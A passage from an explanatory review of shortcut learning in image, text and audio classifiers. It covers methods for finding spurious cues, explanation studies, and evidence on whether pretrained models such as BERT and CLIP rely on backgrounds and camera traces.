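When the unlabelled set is balanced, training strongly favours one head for each cue. This effect weakens as the cues become more correlated in that set, and disappears when they are perfectly correlated.

A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the engineer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. For the fleet, one such picture might be a ferry in a storm. The person has to recognise the ferry but doesn't need to know that the water matters. Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels, but in one experiment a single label was enough.

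On a version of Waterbirds without any training pictures that had an unusual background, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy cue, so choosing between them helps little. The method also did better with 4 labels than last-layer retraining did with 128.

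The unlabelled pictures came from the balanced validation set. An engineer with unlabelled photographs from the same coast as the archive would have far fewer exceptions. The method also did worse on the celebrity portraits, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% on the standard version of the dataset. On the same version, JTT reached 81.1% when the researchers used group labels to choose its settings, but only 40.6% when they used average accuracy.

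Two heads may also find two shortcuts, such as the sea and the camera. On images where those cues disagree, each head would be right about half the time if neither cue predicts the ship better than the other. If both heads scored poorly, the engineer would have reason to train more heads.

The company Aligned AI used a similar idea to recreate the tank story. In a post about it, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe training a classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly but mixed up tanks and forests in an unlabelled set where the link with brightness was weaker. The company's software then produced a second classifier, and the two pictures the classifiers disagreed on most were enough to show which one had learned to recognise tanks.

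This is the company's own demonstration of its product. The post shows 30 pictures at a time, gives no accuracy figures and leaves the technical details to a later paper. The researchers also planted the brightness cue, so the result shows that a modern network can make the mistake in the story, but not that the original network made it.

### Cues that people cannot see or name

All these searches except training heads to disagree need a person or a language model to recognise the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much explanations help when nobody knows what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes changed the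 network's answer to the class with the planted cue more than 85% of the time.

They tried three methods: one that measures reliance on a concept the user supplies, one that lists the most influential training pictures, and heat maps. Heat maps and the concept method could reveal the tag and the stripes when the user already suspected them, but were less effective for the blur. When the researchers used only pictures without the planted cue, none of the methods could reliably separate a network that relied on the cue from a normal one. Heat maps also highlighted a tag that the network did not use.

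The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped people detect the problem unless they were given a hint about possible shortcuts. Even then, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues. Most students in the earlier husky experiment did notice the snow, but it was plainly visible in the pictures they saw.

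*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting even unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on that task.

Automatic searches have similar limits. Hosseini and colleagues tell GPT-4 to drop cues that their object detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight, the cue in the tank story. UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a short program, which excludes topic and writing style. Neither approach is likely to suggest the faint traces that a camera leaves in its pictures.

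### Links that hold in every available picture

Some shortcuts are impossible to detect from the available data. Suppose every patrol boat in the archive is grey and every ferry is white, and the same is true of all the unlabelled photographs. A classifier that uses colour and one that uses hull shape would agree on every picture, leaving no disagreements for a person to resolve by labelling. A heat map would highlight the hull in both cases. A language model might suggest grey paint as a cue, but the engineer would have no natural photographs to test it on.

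Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can correct shortcuts without some prior assumption about them. In this case, the engineer could assume that paint colour should not affect the classification, then photograph a grey ferry or edit a photo of a white one to make it grey.

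## Large pretrained models, 2020 to 2026

A network that has already learned from millions of pictures, or from a large body of text, might not need a carefully balanced archive. Engineers call this earlier training *pretraining* and usually follow it with *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on their own data. If pretraining has taught a network what ships look like, the link between ship and sea in the fleet archive might do little harm.

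Pretraining could remove a shortcut or only make it easier to correct with a few examples. It could also introduce new shortcuts from the pretraining data. The evidence is strongest for easier correction, and there are several cases of new shortcuts.

### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

The best early evidence for pretraining came from language models. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned five models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a dataset in which word overlap between two sentences is a misleading sign that one entails the other. One of the five models had BERT's architecture but started from random weights.

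| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base design | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The model without pretraining did no better than guessing on HANS. Larger models and more pretraining text both improved accuracy, even though training included no information about the shortcut.

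Tu and colleagues then looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, they found 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, apparently by a different rule. Tu and colleagues removed examples in which the hypothesis does not follow, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis shared the most words. After they removed about 25,000 examples, or 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect.

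Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from the few examples in which shared words mislead, rather than teaching them to ignore shared words. The removal covered far more examples than the 727 clearest exceptions, so examples with slightly less overlap probably helped too.

The models also needed longer training to learn from the exceptions. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would have lost much of the gain on HANS. Stopping early had helped, however, with group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. The best stopping point seems to depend on whether a network uses further training to learn a rule that covers the exceptions or only memorises them.

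Pretraining barely helped on PAWS, a harder test. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as a flight from Oslo to Rome and one from Rome to Oslo, and the model must decide whether they mean the same thing. The model without pretraining scored 40.6%, BERT-base scored 36.1%, and the best RoBERTa model scored 42.6%. The training data contained 247 exceptions among 364,000 examples. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS.

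The number of exceptions a pretrained model needs therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. The fleet's 50 exceptions might be enough for the model to tell a car ferry from a small patrol boat, but not to distinguish two patrol boats that differ only in their rigging.

A survey by Du and colleagues, mostly of language models with fewer than a billion parameters, also reports that larger versions of a model lose less accuracy on shifted tests. Compressing a model makes it cheaper to run but less robust, so an engineer who tests a large model and deploys a compressed copy should test the copy too.

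Size did not prevent the problem in a later experiment on Llama models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on instruction-following data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious cue. With a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy fell from 40.1% at the lower share to 37.1% at the higher one. The largest model's accuracy fell the most, by 4.2 points, though differences this small could partly be due to chance.

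### How CLIP compares a picture with text

For images, the case for pretraining rests mainly on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training makes each picture's list more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for other pictures' captions.

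To classify a picture, an engineer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a ferry" and "a photo of a patrol boat". CLIP compares the picture's numbers, I, with each sentence's numbers, T, by their cosine similarity,

s = (I · T) / (|I| |T|),

and chooses the class with the highest value. Because this requires no labelled ship photographs, it is called *zero-shot* classification. The fleet archive cannot teach CLIP its shortcut, since CLIP never trains on it.

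CLIP could still learn a similar shortcut from web data. Suppose it represents each image and sentence with two numbers. The first describes the hull and is negative for ferries, and the second describes the water and is negative when it is calm. An image of a ferry in a storm is at (−1, 3). If ferries on the web mostly appear in calm water, the sentence for "ferry" might be at (−1, −1) and the one for "patrol boat" at (1, 1). The image's cosine similarity is then −0.45 with "ferry" and 0.45 with "patrol boat", so CLIP answers "patrol boat". If the captions linked ferries to calm water only weakly, with the sentences at (−1, −0.2) and (1, 0.2), the similarities would be 0.12 and −0.12, and CLIP would correctly answer "ferry".

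### Why CLIP looked robust

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compared the model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on other image sets that show the same kinds of object but differ in style or source. Earlier networks were much less accurate on these sets than on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced this gap by up to 75%, so where an ordinary network lost 40 points, CLIP might lose only 10. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) independently confirmed the pattern, finding that two CLIP models did better on every ImageNet shift tested than their ImageNet accuracy would predict.

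CLIP's advantage might have come from near-copies of the test pictures among its web training pictures. To check, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed pictures from a training set of 200 million until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures lost 11% of its accuracy on sketches, 6% on artistic renditions, and less on the other tests. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of the advantage.

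But the web also contains many sketches and paintings that do not resemble any particular test picture, so a style missing from ImageNet may be present in CLIP's training data. These tests show that broad training data usefully cover more conditions, but they do not show how CLIP behaves when an object appears in a place where web images rarely show it.

OpenAI's CLIP depended on the background when classifying Waterbirds images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so it presumably learned to associate birds with their backgrounds from web images.

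Roder and Schweighofer found that zero-shot CLIP and SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in text, both did worse on one of their tests than an ordinary network trained for the task. On Spawrious, a benchmark of dogs on different backgrounds, several pretrained models did about as well as methods designed for the task. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the pretraining data and to weaker links between the dogs and their backgrounds.

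### Animals on uncommon backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual tests of CLIP were designed to find failures in networks trained on ImageNet. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to look for CLIP's own failures.

"A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features" (2024) built a dataset from recent photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife, with the backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, the paper used one CLIP model to find the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy, and kept the animal if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow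 but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The next table compares CLIP models with networks trained on ImageNet. "B" and "L" stand for base and large vision transformers, and the number after the slash is the width of their patches in pixels. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network.

| Network | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop in points |
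|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, used to choose the backgrounds | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

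Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the harder backgrounds, including models that were not used to choose those backgrounds. They conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP models to these particular shortcuts. In their table, this holds when the two networks have the same design, but not for every pair. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, lost 20.3 points, more than most of the CLIP models.

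CounterAnimal's backgrounds were chosen because a CLIP model failed on them, which also favours ImageNet networks in the comparison. That CLIP model will do badly on the finished test, and models trained on similar data will probably share some of its failures. ImageNet networks are at a similar disadvantage on tests built from their own failures. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses the earlier tests missed, but poor evidence about which kind of network relies less on backgrounds in general. Comparing them on that question would require backgrounds chosen without using either model's results.

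Adding more images did little to reduce the drop. For the CLIP L/14 model, going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images lowered it from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Pretraining on DataComp-1B, which is smaller than the 2-billion-image set but more carefully filtered, lowered it to 9.4. The design of the pretraining set mattered more than its size, which is evidence against the claim that pretraining makes dataset design unnecessary.

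Wang and colleagues also tested whether learning from captions protects a network during fine-tuning. They placed objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, and in 80% of the training pictures the object appeared on the colour assigned to its class. Fine-tuning CLIP by matching pictures to captions was no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, training aligns an object's name with the background as well as the object when the background is prominent and almost always accompanies the object.

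### How much of the drop comes from the background

An animal in a tree may differ from one in the sky in pose, distance and how much leaves hide it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes for CLIP B/16. They grouped patches of a picture with similar content, hid one group at a time, and measured how much the picture's similarity to the chosen class fell. They then checked whether the important patches lay mostly on the animal or on the background.

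The model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easier pictures and 46.6% of its harder ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easier set and 7.3% in the harder one, so background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point difference in error rate. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably underestimates the background's effect. If snow normally raises the score for "polar bear", a polar bear on grass gets a lower score, and the network may mistake it for another kind of bear. The important patches would all lie on the animal, so the method would not attribute the error to the background, even though adding snow might have corrected it.

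*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests the role of the background more directly with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its background before classifying it. For two large CLIP models, the gap between the easier and harder pictures stayed nearly the same, at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so the background cannot be the only cause of the gap in those models.

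Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR by taking 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP B/16 was about 24 points less accurate on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

In the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, human raters gave the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. But the paper does not compare them with pictures of objects edited onto their usual backgrounds, which Xiao and colleagues had used to measure the damage from cutting and pasting. Part of the 24 points may therefore come from the editing.

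Making the object smaller reduced accuracy more than changing its background. For OpenAI's CLIP L/14, accuracy fell from 56.5% on the varied backgrounds to 28.3% when the objects were also smaller, and the share of errors caused by the background rose from 17% to 30%. The other 17 models showed the same pattern. Distant ships would probably cause the same problem, because the hull is smaller and the sea fills more of the frame.

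### Words inside the picture

CLIP can also make mistakes that a classifier without a text network would not. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for internal features that contributed unexpectedly to an ImageNet class, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and others came from writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to ordinary spurious cues but did much worse with ambiguous names and written words.

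Many coastguard vessels have their service's name painted on the hull, so CLIP might classify them by the words rather than by the ship's appearance. More detailed class descriptions reduced the reliance on shortcuts, particularly on writing, which makes writing easier to correct for than a shortcut that needs new photographs.

### A network pretrained on radar images

Pretraining a network on the kind of image it will classify does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning either. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, did better than the main network, ConvNeXt-Small, when given only the background, but worse on new scenes. ConvNeXt-Small was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table compares the two networks.

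| Images for training and testing | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, vehicle removed | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, vehicle removed | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes, background removed | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The standard tests showed little difference between the two networks on whole images, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X did better in every training run. Shaya suggests that its pretraining may be the cause. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, which teaches a network a lot about the texture of the ground. Nobody has tested this explanation.

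The background-only scores suggest only that pretraining on radar images made the background more available to SARATR-X. Shaya describes the model as relying more on the background, but a background-only control does not measure reliance.

It is also uncertain which of the two networks is more accurate on new scenes. In the ATRNet-STAR paper, SARATR-X was slightly ahead, with 19.5% accuracy against 16.5% for a ConvNeXt, so the result depends on the details of fine-tuning. In both studies, the radar-pretrained network misclassified at least four in five vehicles in new scenes.

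### Traces of the camera

Pretraining introduces some invisible shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and file compression leave in pixels. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, and its settings determine how much.

These traces can predict what a picture shows. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures that still carried their camera settings, those of football tended to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. ImageNet's classes differ slightly in their JPEG settings. The researchers measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It was 0.047 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. It would be 0.9 for ship and sea in the fleet archive.

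Networks trained on the larger ImageNet were more sensitive to compression, but the two collections differ in many other ways. Stojnić and colleagues therefore assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its training pictures used that setting. To measure the effect, they classified test pictures by their most similar labelled pictures. In one version, pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A network that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both.

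As the link grew stronger, the difference between the two versions grew and accuracy on the original test pictures fell. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's make, although the researchers had changed only the compression. Networks trained on captioned web pictures behaved similarly when the researchers strengthened or weakened the link between camera settings and topic.

The traces were fairly easy to suppress. Training on images with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera traces. In networks that were already trained, adding one layer that hid the compression settings also reduced sensitivity to other traces. In Li and colleagues' UrbanCars experiments, by contrast, correcting one shortcut increased errors from the other. One correction may work on several traces here because compression and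 camera traces both lie in fine pixel patterns.

### New sounds over new backgrounds

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) examines the same questions in sound. It mixed recordings of events such as coughs with background sounds such as vacuum cleaners and sirens, which were 8 decibels quieter. Each model had to learn new classes from a few labelled recordings. In the matched tests, each class's test recordings had the same backgrounds as its labelled examples. In the shifted tests, the backgrounds changed and could be ones that other classes also used.

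The researchers froze four large pretrained audio models and attached different simple classifiers to them. One classifier averages the features of each class's labelled recordings and assigns a test recording to the class with the nearest average. Another, Proto-LP, also uses the unlabelled test recordings and spreads labels through groups of similar ones. The table gives results with five labelled recordings per class and includes a small network without large-scale pretraining.

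| Model | Nearest average, matched | Nearest average, shifted | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 71.9% | 61.2% | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With the nearest-average classifier, pretraining greatly raised accuracy but left a gap of 8 to 13 points, compared with 11 for the small network. With Proto-LP, the gap almost disappeared for the pretrained models. These models had features that separated the events from the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same when they retrained only the last layer of image networks.

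Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain this by saying that a new background changes the length of a recording's feature vector but not its direction, so classifiers that ignore length should do better. Their own table fits this poorly, because a classifier based on cosine similarity, which ignores length, still had gaps of 9 to 12 points on the large models. Proto-LP's advantage seems to come from using the unlabelled recordings. That limits where it can help, because an engineer needs a batch of recordings from the new conditions before classifying any of them.

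More labelled examples sometimes widened the gap. For the small network with the nearest-average classifier, the gap was 2 points with one example per class and 11 points with five. When extra examples have the same backgrounds, a classifier can learn the background along with the event.

### Language as a guide for image training

A pretrained language model might help train an image network on a biased dataset. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. *Explicit guidance* penalizes the network when the similarities between pictures differ from the similarities between written descriptions of their classes. *Implicit guidance* passes the image features through a frozen block from a language model before classifying them.

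| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Women without blond hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Men with blond hair | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |

The last two rows of the table come from a version of CelebA in which nearly all the blond people in the training set are women and nearly all the others are men. Both methods improved results for every group in the table, but the improved networks still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. On a set of small photographs in which each class had its own colour tint, accuracy without the usual tints rose only from 16.5% to 18.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. A network can learn from class descriptions which classes resemble each other, but apparently it did not learn from them to ignore the tint.

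### Multimodal models

Models that answer questions about images often use an image encoder like CLIP's, so they may inherit its shortcuts. Wang and colleagues tested two early models of this kind on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per image. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easier backgrounds to 39.7% on the harder ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%.

The paper describes the accuracy drops for MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5 as smaller than CLIP's, but these models had less accuracy to lose. As a share of their starting accuracy, MiniGPT4 lost 17% and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, compared with 18% for OpenAI's CLIP L/14. The CLIP scores in the comparison are identical to those from the test with 1,000 possible answers, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

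These models date from 2023, and later ones train on different data in different ways. The SpurLens results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 show that missing context still affected some newer models, but they do not show how models from late 2026 behave. Measuring that would require testing them on the same objects against usual and unusual backgrounds.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) has a design that could help address shortcut learning. It pairs 499 pictures that conflict with common sense with 499 ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each picture, a language model wrote a question answerable from general knowledge and three versions of a text to accompany it. For the unusual pictures, the false version of the text supports the expected answer instead of what the picture shows.

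A model that answers wrongly after reading false text may be relying on the text or on what such scenes usually contain. Comparing its answers to the same picture with different texts helps to separate the two causes. The ordinary pictures serve as a control, since a model that also fails on those may simply be bad at the questions. A version of the test with ships could show a ferry in a storm, once with a caption that calls it a patrol boat and once with no caption. If the model answered "patrol boat" only with the caption, the error would be due to the caption rather than the stormy sea.
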